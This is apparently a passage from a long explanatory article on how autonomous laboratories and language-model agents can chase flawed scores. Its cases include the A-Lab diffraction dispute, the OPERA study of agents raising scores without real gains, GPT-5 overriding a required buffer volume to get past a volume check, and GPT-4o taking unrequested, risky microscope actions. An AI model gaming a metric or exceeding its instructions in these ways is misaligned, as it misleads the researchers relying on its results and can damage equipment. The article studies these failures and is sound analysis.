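Cutting the residence time from 10 minutes to 1 roughly quadruples the hourly output but leaves more starting material than product in the collection flask. Hourly output keeps rising towards a ceiling of 300 mmol as the residence time shrinks, so the search will end at the fastest flow the pump allows.

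This may be what the chemists want if the starting material is cheap and easy to recycle. If it is expensive, or the mixture is hard to separate, the highest-scoring recipe could be the worst one to use. Including both speed and yield in the score limits the problem, as the 9:1 weighting in the trifluoromethylation campaign did. Fath and colleagues optimised yield and purity together, using an infrared spectrometer and a mass spectrometer.

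### One number from a whole spectrum

Chromatography produces separate peaks, but other instruments return a broad spectrum or an image, which a formula has to reduce to a single number. Harris, Vasudevan and Liu (2024) call this formula a scalarizer in *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments*. Researchers usually set it before the campaign begins, when they know least about what the data will look like.

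Harris and colleagues illustrate the weakness with real spectra of light-emitting materials. A common scalarizer takes the wavelength of the highest peak, which indicates the colour of the emitted light and helps researchers estimate the material's band gap, an electronic property. Two of the materials scored 415 and 418 nanometres, which an optimiser would treat as nearly the same. But one spectrum was strongly lopsided and the other had a second peak on its shoulder, and these features pointed to different physical processes. X-ray diffraction patterns raise similar problems of interpretation, as the dispute over the A-Lab's materials showed.

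They also ran a simulation in which part of the search range produced very noisy spectra. In 50 steps, an ordinary Bayesian optimiser placed many of its measurements in the noisy part, which made its model of the material worse. The acquisition function in that test selected points for the greatest uncertainty, not the highest score, so this was not specification gaming.

An optimiser that scores each spectrum by its highest point can raise its score by making the measurement noisier. The highest point in a noisy spectrum is, on average, higher than the true peak, because taking the maximum favours points that noise has raised. If there is no signal and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 units, the average of 100 readings is close to zero, but the highest is typically about 5. This upward error grows with the noise, so if exposure time is among the settings, an optimiser can raise its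 score by taking shorter exposures. The arithmetic is certain, but no laboratory optimiser has been documented exploiting it.

### Automated microscopes

Microscopists have discussed this kind of problem more openly than most. Electron microscopes now produce images faster than people can judge them, and manufacturers increasingly let outside software control the instrument. The opinion piece *Human-in-the-loop* (Kalinin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an experiment's objective from its reward. The objective might be a more stable material for solar cells, and finding out whether one microscope session contributed to it may take years and several other experiments. The reward has to be available during or just after the session so that the software can act on it.

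Kalinin and colleagues describe reward hacking, the pursuit of a "nominally correct reward that fails to align with the experiment objective", as a potential problem. They build such systems but report no case of it on a microscope. They are most concerned about rewards that arrive only after several steps. They consider image resolution a safer reward because software can compute it from the image immediately.

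Even a simple image score can rise when the image gets worse. One measure of sharpness is the squared difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, averaged over the image. A focused image has larger differences than a blurred one, but random noise also makes neighbouring pixels differ. It adds 2s² to the score, where s is the typical size of the noise. Suppose a well-focused image has real differences of 10 units and noise of 3, so it scores 100 + 18 = 118. A blurred image with real differences of 6 and noise of 8 scores 36 + 128 = 164. An optimiser that controls focus and scan speed could therefore move towards fast, noisy, blurred scans. For this reason, practical focus scores are often calculated from a smoothed image.

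A score can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (2026), Kalinin replays real electron microscope data as a simulated campaign, scored by the strength of the signal between 0.52 and 0.70 electronvolts. A map of the signal between 0.8 and 1.0 electronvolts looks different, so the choice of band determines which parts of the sample count as interesting. Kalinin treats changing the band as changing the scientific objective, though in the software it means changing two numbers. He also finds that the models and strategies that were good at locating a strong signal differed from those that were good at learning how structure relates to signal across the sample, so a campaign can do well at one and poorly at the other.

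In *Rewards-based image analysis in microscopy*, Barakati, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose using rewards to choose the image processing also, with software selecting and tuning each operation to raise a reward. This would replace settings that people now adjust by hand, often over weeks. It would also give the optimiser control over the last step between the experiment and the measured result. For example, a sharpening filter raises the sharpness score of any image without adding information about the sample. Human selection is biased too, since researchers often analyse only the two or three best images from a day's work for publication, according to Barakati and colleagues.

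### How many cases are on record?

A short search found no published case in chemistry or materials science in which a closed-loop optimiser settled on a measurement artefact. The nearest was the comparison of runs 19 and 39. The search may have missed some cases because it was brief and did not cover biology.

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent-run campaign that came close to this problem. A system called ÓPTIMA searched for a surface on which a droplet would sit at a target angle of 65° ± 1°. The measurement failed partway through, but ÓPTIMA identified and corrected the fault. The campaign brought the angle from 71.4° to 67.8°, just outside the target range. A failed measurement leads to gaming only if the bad readings look like good ones and attract further runs. This case shows that measurements do fail during real campaigns and that software can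 sometimes detect the failure.

In *Noise-aware optimization in nominally identical manufacturing and measuring systems*, Schenk, Hernández-del-Valle and colleagues (2026) found a systematic difference between 3D printers that no setting in the search accounted for. They used three printers of the same make and model, with close serial numbers, and scored each part by how close its weight came to the weight expected from its design. With the same settings, one printer consistently made lighter parts and another made heavier ones, and the three ranges of weights hardly overlapped. Errors persisted on individual machines when the researchers optimised all three printers together, but shrank towards zero when they optimised each one separately.

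The printers really did produce parts of different weights, so the scales did not cause the difference here. But Schenk and colleagues warn that differences between instruments can "silently bias" an optimiser that does not model them. If a laboratory had two detectors and one read 5% high, recipes that happened to be measured on that detector would look better, and the search would favour them. The printers' score can also miss defects, because a part with too much plastic in one corner and a hole in another can have exactly the right weight. Neither of these last two problems appears in the study's results.

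The absence of published cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Chemists tend to find faulty measurements during setup, as Christensen and colleagues did with their slurries, and a campaign that ends with an artefact is unappealing to publish. But many campaigns end with someone isolating the product. A modest artefact could go unnoticed at that step, but an error as large as the one in condition B probably would not.

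Sorting false readings from real discoveries is hard to automate. Snapp and Brown (2023), in *Driving school for self-driving labs*, draw on a campaign of more than 25,000 experiments on the mechanical properties of 3D-printed structures. They advise against letting software discard outliers, because an exceptional structure is likely to look like one. An artefact that inflates the score can also look like an outlier. They recommend deciding whether to trust a run by using all the available information about it, and plotting a second property next to the score. Toughness alone, for instance, does not distinguish a soft, stretchy structure from a stiff, brittle one.

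### Drug screens and evolved enzymes

Biology has better-documented parallels, though not from autonomous laboratories. Drug companies routinely test hundreds of thousands of compounds for an effect on a protein, and they usually read the result as a change in light. Some compounds change the light without having the intended effect, a problem chemists call assay interference. These compounds may fluoresce, absorb the light the instrument should detect, or clump into particles that trap the protein.

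A measurement artifact can even reverse the sign of an effect. Many cell tests use luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, to report whether a gene is active. Some compounds bind to luciferase and block it, but the binding also protects the enzyme from breakdown inside the cell. The enzyme then accumulates, and the cells can glow more brightly than untreated ones, so the compound appears to have switched the gene on.

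Selecting for high readings also selects compounds that interfere with the test. Suppose that in a collection of 100,000 compounds, 100 have the desired effect, 1,000 others interfere with the test, and all 1,100 give a high reading. Ten out of every eleven apparent hits are then false, although only 1% of the collection interferes. Screening laboratories expect this and retest their hits with a method that uses a different signal. Such a screen works through a fixed list, whereas an optimiser would go on to test more compounds similar to the false hits.

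Directed evolution, a method for improving enzymes, is closer to an autonomous laboratory because it repeats the selection. Researchers mutate the gene for an enzyme, test the variants, and use the best as parents for the next round. Layzell's algorithm works the same way, but it varies switches instead of DNA. People in the field use the maxim "you get what you screen for" to describe the result.

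The maxim comes from practical experience. The reaction of interest is often slow to measure, so researchers test the enzyme on a substitute molecule that releases a coloured dye when cut. After several rounds of testing, they may have an enzyme that is much better at cutting the substitute but no better at the real task. The colour also gets stronger if the cells make more of the enzyme. That may satisfy a manufacturer who wants more activity per litre of culture, but it doesn't give a chemist a faster enzyme.

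## Did the A-Lab make the materials its software reported?

The best-documented dispute about an autonomous laboratory's readings concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days. In March 2024, chemists at Princeton and University College London argued that none of the compounds was new and that the software had misidentified most of them. The Berkeley team corrected its paper in January 2026. The whole dispute is about the X-ray patterns the A-Lab's software used to determine whether each powder was the intended compound.

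### From target to verdict

The researchers took their targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. They kept compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly stable and that had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of about 200,000 known crystals.

For each target, a model trained on published syntheses suggested up to five sets of starting powders, and a second model suggested a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer for eight minutes. Software then estimated the target's share of the product by weight. If that share was above 50%, the search for that compound ended. Otherwise a program called ARROWS3 proposed further recipes until one exceeded 50% or none were left. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in all, about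 six per target.

The search for CaFe2P2O9, a calcium iron phosphate, shows how the retries worked. As Szymanski and colleagues describe in their supplement, the first four recipes gave mostly glass at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C the same four gave two simpler phosphates. Combining these into the target would release only 8 millielectronvolts per atom, so they had little tendency to react. ARROWS3 then tried two new combinations of starting powders. At 900 °C one of them formed a different intermediate, which would release about ten times as much energy in forming the target. At 1,000 °C the software reported that the product was 75% target, and the search stopped.

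### Reading a diffraction pattern

A crystal is a small arrangement of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in three dimensions. The repetition creates stacks of parallel atomic layers. X-rays scattered from successive layers reinforce each other only at angles where

2 × d × sin θ = λ

where d is the distance between layers, λ is the wavelength and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. A powder contains a huge number of grains pointing in all directions, so some grains always lie at the right angle for each set of layers. A detector that sweeps through the angles therefore records a series of peaks.

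The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell. Their heights depend on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. The pattern of a mixed powder is the sum of its components' patterns.

Chemists usually interpret a powder pattern by proposing a structure and testing it. In Rietveld refinement, a computer calculates the pattern that a model crystal would give, compares it with the measured one at every angle, and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. A common measure of the remaining misfit is

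R_wp = √[ Σ w (measured − computed)² / Σ w (measured)² ]

where the sums run over all the angles and w gives more weight to the more precise readings. A perfect match gives zero. For a mixture, the model contains several compounds, and the proportions that fit best become the estimate of how much of each is present. The method adjusts the compounds somebody has entered and cannot suggest one that is missing from the list.

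The A-Lab automated both steps. A neural network compared each pattern with simulated patterns of candidate compounds and picked the most likely. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, then did the refinement. Its training rewarded lowering R_wp and penalized crashing the fitting software or taking too many steps without improvement. The team trained it on eight patterns from samples of a single compound, a lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, where it recovered roughly the right proportions. This was narrow preparation for targets that spanned 33 elements and often came out of the furnace mixed with by-products.

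### Why a better fit can be a worse answer

A cubic unit cell has one adjustable value, the length of its edge. The least symmetric kind of cell has six: three lengths and three angles. Symmetry also forces many atoms in a model to move together, and lowering it lets them move separately.

Every extra adjustable quantity gives the refinement another way to lower R_wp. The symmetric model is a special case of the less symmetric one, with the lengths equal and the angles at 90°, so the best fit of the less symmetric model can never be worse, even if the crystal really is cubic. The extra freedom may absorb noise, a slightly wrong peak shape or an impurity left out of the model. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, advise choosing the more symmetric model when the two fit about equally well. They add that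 R_wp cannot distinguish a trivial misfit from a serious one. A small error in the shape of a tall peak can raise R_wp as much as a missing peak does, but a missing peak may mean the whole model is wrong.

In the A-Lab dispute, the competing models often differed in whether the crystal was ordered or disordered. Many oxides contain two metals with atoms of similar size, and these metals can either occupy separate positions, which makes the crystal ordered, or share the same positions at random, which makes it disordered. Ordering often lowers the symmetry or enlarges the unit cell. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because its calculations need a whole atom at every position.

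### What the critics found

Leeman and colleagues examined the 41 compounds reported as successes and two more that the Berkeley researchers had finished by hand. They reconstructed the data from published plots, a method they call "not ideal", and they do not claim that their own fits are definitive. They then listed the errors in the 36 samples that the Berkeley team had classed as more than half target material.

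| Error | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is so poor that it cannot support the identification | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit differs from the one predicted | 8 |
| The predicted crystal is ordered, a disordered version is already known, and the data do not show order | 24 |
| The identification is correct, but the compound was already known | 3 |

Many samples have more than one error, and only CaFe2P2O9 has none. From the 24 samples in the third row, the critics estimate that two thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds. They accept that the A-Lab made three compounds as predicted, or 5% of the 58 targets. Other researchers had described all three between 2021 and 2023, so Leeman and colleagues conclude that the A-Lab discovered nothing new. That conclusion is a little harsh in the case of CaFe2P2O9, because the paper describing it as a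 natural mineral appeared only after the Berkeley team had submitted its own.

### One compound: Mg3NiO4

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same cubic structure as table salt. They mix in any proportion, and chemists have studied these mixtures, in which magnesium and nickel occupy the metal positions at random, for decades. The Materials Project predicted an ordered version of one composition, Mg3NiO4, with nickel at the corners of each cube and magnesium at the centres of its faces.

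The ordered crystal should give a peak at about 21.1° that the disordered one lacks. Seen along one edge of the cube, its layers alternate between one with equal amounts of nickel and magnesium and one with magnesium only. Both contain the same amount of oxygen. At 21.1°, X-rays from neighbouring layers arrive exactly out of step and cancel, apart from the difference between the layers:

strength of the scattered wave ∝ scattering by nickel − scattering by magnesium

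Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium has 12, so the peak should be easy to see if the crystal is ordered. In a disordered crystal, every layer has the same average composition, so the waves cancel completely and no peak appears. The published pattern has no peak there. The structure file that the Berkeley team supplied for this fit also describes a disordered crystal, unlike the prediction, so Leeman and colleagues counted the second and third errors in the table against it.

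The size of the unit cell suggests what the sample was. The edge of the cube is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the sample (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In a random mixture, the length changes roughly in proportion to the composition, so

share of nickel = (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

About a quarter of the metal atoms in the sample were nickel, as in the recipe. This is good evidence that the sample had the intended composition and belonged to the long-known series of random mixtures.

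Other compounds do not allow such a clear test. The target Sn2Sb2Pb4O13 differs from a known compound only in that its tin and antimony atoms are ordered. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so ordering would barely change the X-ray diffraction pattern. Leeman and colleagues fitted the data well with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide. For a magnesium copper vanadate, the peak that would reveal ordering lies at 9.3°, below the 10° at which the A-Lab's scans began.

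In these cases the data cannot rule out the ordered crystal. Leeman and colleagues argue that a material should be assumed to be known unless the evidence favours a new one. That rule is sensible for claims of discovery, but it means part of their conclusion rests on a lack of evidence for new materials. They acknowledge that better recipes might still produce the predicted compounds.

### The replies and the correction

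Leeman and colleagues report that, early in the dispute, the Berkeley group conceded that the A-Lab did not meet human standards. But the group maintained that the system quickly proves a substance can be made, and that human chemists can then improve the synthesis. The group also said that the materials were new to the A-Lab. The critics replied that the data did not prove the substances could be made, and that the title and abstract had led readers to understand "novel" differently.

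In the formal *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues largely accepted the second point. They wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound they had mistakenly included in the training data, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They also repeated the refinements by hand and concluded that the software had been right about 36 of the 40. The other four were inconclusive because known compounds had patterns too similar to the targets'. Peer reviewers assessed this re-analysis.

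The correction lists 36 compounds and the critics' table has 36 samples, but the two sets differ. Only the critics' set includes the compound that the correction removed and two compounds, one of them Mg3NiO4, that the A-Lab had failed to make before people reground or reheated the samples. The correction's set must also include at least three samples that were less than half target, because the critics counted seven of these among the original 41 successes. The A-Lab stopped retrying a compound once a sample reached the 50% threshold, but the published total also included compounds that never reached it.

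### What remains in dispute

One disagreement is about what counts as a successful synthesis. Under the corrected paper's definition, a synthesis succeeds if it produces an ordered or partly disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues reject this definition because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. Mg3NiO4 is therefore a success under the paper's definition but not under theirs, even if both sides agree on what the synthesis produced.

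Other disagreements are about which compounds the samples contained. According to Szymanski and colleagues, none of the 36 confirmed patterns can be fitted satisfactorily without the target, though many samples contain prominent by-products. The critics' own fits are hard to reconcile with the original identifications. For the target Ba2ZrSnO6, they found 44% of a known barium tin oxide, 21% of the disordered version of the target, and two unreacted starting materials. If they are right, material with the target's composition was present but made up well under half of the sample by weight. For K2TiCr(PO4)3, a known chromium-free phosphate and some separate chromium oxide account for the peaks, so it is unclear whether any chromium entered the crystal.

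The correction cannot fully settle such questions because its re-analysis improved the interpretation of the original diffraction patterns but added no independent measurement, such as the chemical composition of individual grains. Leeman and colleagues also cite a preprint by Yamamoto and colleagues, which found that the atomic layers of another target, Ba6Na2Ta2V2O17, stack differently than predicted. A brief search found no published response to the correction from the critics.

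The experiments took 17 days, and the correction came more than two years after the paper. Leeman and colleagues had warned that if people still have to analyse the samples, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one. The A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American, so the gap between making samples and checking them could widen.

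### A faulty grader or a gamed one?

The A-Lab case contains good evidence of faulty grading on real equipment, since the A-Lab researchers themselves withdrew four identifications. A faulty grader leads to gaming only if the search drifts towards the samples it grades wrongly, and whether that happened here is a separate question.

The retries give some reason to doubt the reported successes. If a failed recipe has a 5% chance of passing by mistake, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in six attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. More attempts therefore produce more false successes, even if the later recipes are no better. The A-Lab's errors were probably not independent, though. The software simulated the targets' diffraction patterns from computed, ordered structures. If its library lacked the known disordered version of a target, every recipe that made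 the disordered compound could have passed.

The marks also influenced later experiments. ARROWS3 kept a list of the reactions it had inferred from earlier samples and used it to choose new recipes. The list includes reactions that produce Ba2ZrSnO6 and KMn3O6, two compounds that the critics believe the A-Lab misidentified. Such an error could lead a search to more errors, but nobody has shown that it did.

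Most of the evidence is against gaming. Of the 36 confirmed successes, 30 came from recipes proposed by literature-trained models, which were not given the grader's scores. ARROWS3 improved the yield of only nine targets. It ranked recipes by calculated reaction energies and the intermediates already observed. It did not model which conditions would score highest, so it was less able than a Bayesian optimiser to converge on a misleading reading. The search for CaFe2P2O9 took several rounds of retries and produced the only sample in which the critics found no significant problem.

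Mg3NiO4 is a counterexample because the automated search did not report making it. The A-Lab's list of reactions even includes magnesium oxide and nickel oxide combining to form MgNiO2, one of the known disordered mixtures. The researchers reground and reheated the sample and reported the success themselves.

The fitting program was also an optimiser. It minimised R_wp, but the intended goal was a correct description of the sample. It could in principle have lowered R_wp with a wrong but flexible model, although it could change the cell dimensions and the proportions of the compounds but not move atoms within the cell or choose the next recipe. Exploiting a flexible model would also have left small misfits, whereas the critics complained that the fits for half the samples were very poor. When an automated fit failed, people sometimes searched for a better one by substituting a disordered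 structure and trying again. The critics object that this changed the prediction to match the data.

Faulty grading is therefore a better description of what happened inside the loop than gaming. The search could plausibly have exploited the grader through its retries, but this is undocumented. Checking samples from both the first and later recipes with a more reliable method could test for this. If the search had exploited the grader, false successes should be more common among the later recipes.

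The choice of targets comes closer to specification gaming. The team's filter selected compounds that were predicted to be stable but absent from the ICSD. An ordered version of a known disordered material can easily meet both conditions. It is likely to be predicted stable because a close relative exists, and it has no ICSD entry because nobody has made that exact arrangement. Such a filter will therefore tend to select slightly altered copies of known materials, which could explain why the critics found so many. The filter ran once and was not adjusted using experimental results, but its selections met the literal test for novelty without necessarily being new to science. As with Layzell's NOT gate, whether this counts as gaming depends on what the researchers wanted. If they only needed materials that were new to the platform, as the correction states, the filter worked as intended.

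## Do language-model agents chase the score when they run experiments?

In some newer laboratories, a language model rather than a statistical method chooses the experiments. Such an agent has learned a good deal of physics and chemistry in training, and could in principle use it to reject a score that makes no physical sense. Xu and colleagues tested this in OPERA, a study of agents running simulated optical experiments. When the agents saw only a score, the score often rose without the experiment improving. Studies of agents on real instruments have so far reported related problems, but not a score that rises while the experiment gets no better.

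### A visible score and a hidden one

The agents in OPERA worked on digital twins of three experiments. One shaped a laser beam, one measured the depth of a surface, and the third used interferometry to work out a surface's shape from how light waves overlap. At each step the agent chose an action, such as projecting a new pattern or reprocessing recorded data. New measurements counted against a fixed budget.

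Each step produced a visible score, a single number summarizing progress, and a set of residuals, which measured how far the experiment was from meeting each of several physical conditions. Both were computed from data that a real instrument would provide. True performance was measured against a reference hidden from all the agents, such as the real height of the surface.

Xu and colleagues counted an event whenever the score rose by more than its test-retest variation but true performance did not improve by more than its own tolerance. An event could therefore make the experiment worse or make no difference. Across 90 problems, they obtained 7,486 valid decisions from GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and Claude Opus 4.7. Claude ran only on a separate subset of 60 problems, with 411 valid decisions, and is not included in the paired comparisons.

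In half the runs, the agent received a neutral instruction to give the next valid action within the budget. In the other half, it received an instruction to prioritise an immediate rise in the score.

| What the agent saw | Events, neutral instruction | Events, told to prioritise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 23.6% of decisions | 39.0% |
| Score and residuals | 0.9% | 1.9% |

Events occurred in 23.6% of decisions even when nobody pushed the agents towards the score. Pushing them added 15 percentage points when they saw only the score, but just 1 point when they also saw the residuals. Some of the 23.6% may be luck, because even a random action sometimes raises a score without a real improvement. This part of the study had no group that chose actions at random, so the share due to luck is unknown. The gap between the two kinds of feedback held under all 25 combinations of stricter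 and looser tolerances. It also held in a separate test in which GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, which the models could not do in the main runs.

### How the score came apart from the result

In beam shaping, a programmable screen shapes a laser beam into a chosen pattern, such as a grid of spots. The score did not fully account for light that landed outside the pattern, so it could rise while more light missed the pattern. In a hypothetical example, one setting puts 60% of the light into spots that vary in brightness by 10%, and another puts 30% into spots that vary by 5%. If the score depends mainly on how even the spots are, the second setting scores higher, although it puts only half as much light into them.

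The depth task used structured light. A projector casts stripes on an object, a camera records how the surface bends them, and software calculates a height for each pixel. The score could rise with coverage, the share of pixels that had a height. But software can assign a height to a pixel in deep shadow, where the camera records little except noise. If a more lenient processing step raises coverage from 80% to 90% and all the new heights are noise, the map looks more complete but contains no more information.

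Interferometry produced fewer events. The instrument shifts one light wave by known amounts and records the brightness each time:

I = A + B × cos(φ + δ)

where I is the brightness at one pixel, A is its average, B is the contrast, δ is the known shift and φ is the phase, which gives the height of the surface. Software finds the values of A, B and φ that best fit the recordings. Because φ is both what the experimenters want and part of the fit, a better fit usually means a better answer. A good fit is still no guarantee. With only three recordings, the formula can match any errors in them exactly, since it has three unknowns to adjust. The A-Lab's flexible crystal models had a similar weakness.

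### More information or better-organised information?

The residuals provided more information, and the agents received it in separate, labelled channels. To find out which mattered, Xu and colleagues gave the agents the score and a single number that combined all the residuals with equal weight. Events fell from 39.5% of decisions with the score alone to 11.6% with the combined number and 2.3% with the full set of residuals.

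Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the agents any information at all about the missing conditions. The rest came from keeping the channels separate, but this comparison does not show whether the organisation itself helped, because separate readings also contain more information than their average. A cleaner test gave agents the same residual values with the names removed and the positions shuffled. Restoring the names, units and limits saved 8.6% of the full budget, and adding descriptions of the physical conditions saved another 5.3%. The labels helped the agents work efficiently, but this test did not measure how often the score misled them.

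Xu and colleagues audited individual decisions by copying the simulator's state at a given decision and trying the agent's choice alongside five alternatives. In the depth task, agents with only the score chose the best of the six actions 2% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. Agents with residuals chose it 34% of the time. The depth audit covered only three groups of problems, but a result so far below chance suggests that the score led the agents away from the best action.

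The same people designed the scores and the residuals, so they knew what each score left out and could build a residual to measure it. OPERA is good evidence that agents will use a residual if they get one. It does not show what an agent would do if nobody had noticed what the score left out, which is the more dangerous case in a laboratory.

### How much did the language model contribute?

On 270 further test problems, agents with residuals reached the target and stayed there in 75.8% of cases. Four simpler strategies did so in 33.9% to 60.1% of cases. One of these gave the agents decoy residuals with realistic values unrelated to the experiment, so having more numbers to read does not by itself explain the benefit.

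The agents' advantage over stronger competitors was small or absent. Constrained Bayesian optimisation, which models physical requirements as well as the score, used about the same budget as the agents under familiar conditions. Under changed conditions, the agents used less, by 2.6% of the full budget. Established optical methods did better than the agents by 2.7% in familiar conditions and worse by 4.6% in changed ones. The agents' final true performance was also lower, by 1.2% to 2.0% of the full scale.

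Xu and colleagues then replaced the language model with a fixed rule that ranked the options in advance, giving it the same residuals and actions. The rule used 0.8% less of the budget than the agents in familiar conditions, but the agents used 2.5% less in changed conditions and 0.9% less overall. The quality of the feedback evidently mattered much more than the sophistication of the system using it.

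None of this shows that the agents intended to cheat. An event means only that one number rose and another did not, and an agent that receives only the first number may have no way of knowing about the second.

The agents made all of these decisions in simulation. The researchers later ran some of the chosen protocols on three real instruments, but they froze the protocols first and gave the agents no readings from the hardware. In the main depth-measurement set-up, the transferred protocol needed 60.0% of the projection budget on average, compared with 95.8% for a standard sequence of patterns. A separate laser microscope supplied the reference heights. These results are reasonable evidence that the simulated depth task resembled the real one, but they do not show whether an agent would chase a flawed score on live equipment.

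### What agents have optimised on real instruments

GPT-5 had a live score to pursue while designing experiments to make protein more cheaply. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announces a 40% cut in "protein production cost", achieved with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free synthesis makes protein without living cells, by mixing lysate, the contents of broken-up bacteria, with DNA and other ingredients. GPT-5 designed the recipes, and Ginkgo tested them in its cloud laboratory, a robotic facility that accepts experiments over a network.

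Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, define the objective as

cost per gram = cost of ingredients per litre ÷ grams of protein per litre

The best recipe cost $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre. The earlier team had concentrated on the minor ingredients, which left lysate and DNA accounting for more than 90% of the cost. Smith and colleagues included both in the objective, so GPT-5 could not score well by saving only on the cheaper ingredients. The cost per gram still excludes plastic plates, machine time and purification, which would all matter to a manufacturer.

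The laboratory estimated the amount of green fluorescent protein from the sample's brightness, so anything that made the sample brighter would have lowered the calculated cost. Each plate also carried samples with known amounts of purified protein, which were used to convert brightness into grams. Those samples contained lysate but not the extra ingredients that GPT-5 was varying, so they could not correct for an ingredient that changed the brightness without changing the amount of protein.

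Differences in acidity could plausibly inflate a fluorescence reading without any increase in the amount of protein, though this has not been documented. Green fluorescent proteins generally dim in acid, and GPT-5 found that readings were higher with more buffer, which resists changes in acidity. GPT-5 attributed this to buffer keeping protein production going, which is probably the main effect. Some of the gain could have come from brighter protein, but the laboratory diluted every sample with a neutral buffer before the reading, which would have reduced any difference in brightness caused by acidity.

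The researchers retested the best recipes in larger wells and in tubes. This was a useful check on whether the recipes worked elsewhere, but they again took the final reading by fluorescence. The ranking also changed. Of the six recipes they list, the one that was cheapest in tubes made the least protein in the small wells where GPT-5 had searched. Smith and colleagues attribute differences between vessels mainly to oxygen supply.

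They also tried one of the six recipes on twelve other proteins. Six of the twelve were visible on a gel, as was the fluorescent protein. A gel separates proteins by size and does not rely on their glow, so this confirms that the recipe made protein, though not how much. The six that did not appear suggest that a recipe tuned on one protein may need more work for others. The "protein production cost" in the announcement is the cost of the ingredients for one test protein.

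GPT-5 accounts for only part of the fall in cost. The largest improvement came when the researchers gave it internet access, analysis tools and the paper describing the best earlier recipe, but they also improved the lysate and DNA at about the same time. Everyone on the study worked, or had worked, for OpenAI or Ginkgo.

A smaller example comes from an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) asked an agent to tune the controller that moves the tip up and down. The agent ran an evolutionary algorithm that scored each setting by how well the forward and backward scans agreed. Over 15 generations, the similarity rose from a range of 0.39–0.77 to above 0.81, where 1 means identical images. A controller that hardly moved the tip could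 also score well by producing two matching flat images. The search instead moved towards a more responsive controller, and a larger scan showed the features of the test grid clearly, so agreement between scans seems to have been a good guide here.

### Going beyond the limits

Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 fill in a structured form for each plate rather than control the robots directly. Software then checked the form for permitted ingredients, volumes, repeats and controls. The team requested twice as many designs as it needed because some always failed.

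One design passed these checks because GPT-5 changed a number it was supposed to leave alone. Each reaction had a total volume of 20 microlitres, including 2 microlitres of a required base buffer. GPT-5 tried to override the buffer volume to make room for more of the other ingredients. The total on the form stayed within the limit, but the actual reactions exceeded it. The researchers discovered this only after the plate had run, and then tightened the check.

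The researchers describe the episode as a hallucination. It also fits the definition of specification gaming, since GPT-5's design satisfied the written volume limit without meeting its purpose, and it happened on real equipment. However, nothing in the study suggests that getting around the limit improved the plate's score.

The researchers found only one other flawed plate among the 480, and it resulted from an ordinary mistake. GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every well on the plate received only glucose and ribose. The wells made no protein, so a search for more protein would not have returned to that design.

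Agents can also do things that nobody asked for. Mandal and colleagues gave four models 100 tasks on their microscope, with three attempts at each. The best of the four, GPT-4o, failed in 29% of attempts. Most of its failures came from bad code, but in 5.7% of attempts it departed from its instructions. In one case the researchers asked it only to change the cantilever, the flexible lever that holds the tip, but it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways.

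Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour sleepwalking. It is not specification gaming, because the extra actions did not raise any score. Most optimisers can vary only the settings they are given, but an agent that writes its own code may act outside them, so experimenters cannot rely on instructions alone to define the search. For the most delicate operations, such as laser alignment, the researchers withheld the relevant documentation from the agent. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the error rates are probably a poor guide to those of current models.

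A chromatography experiment from November 2026 used stronger limits. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) had an agent choose which samples to measure from a 28-well plate to find the best oxidant for making an azo compound, a type of orange-red dye. A researcher first approved the objective, the measurement method, the number of injections and the permitted wells. Software outside the language model then checked each request before it reached the instrument.

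The checks rejected or deferred 12 requests during 465 tool calls. Most were for routine reasons, such as a full queue or a well that was already waiting. Once, the agent tried to start an injection before the researcher had enabled it. After the software rejected the request, the agent posted it for the researcher to review. None of the 12 looks like an attempt to improve a result, though the agent had little opportunity to do so because people had designed and prepared all the reactions.

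The researcher committed the clearest breach of the approval system. Soon after approving the campaign, they asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the database record. The campaign used only 20 injections, and the agent did not exceed its authority. But a limit that someone can change without approval protects the experiment only as long as nobody has a reason to change it.

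### Can an agent recognise a false reading?

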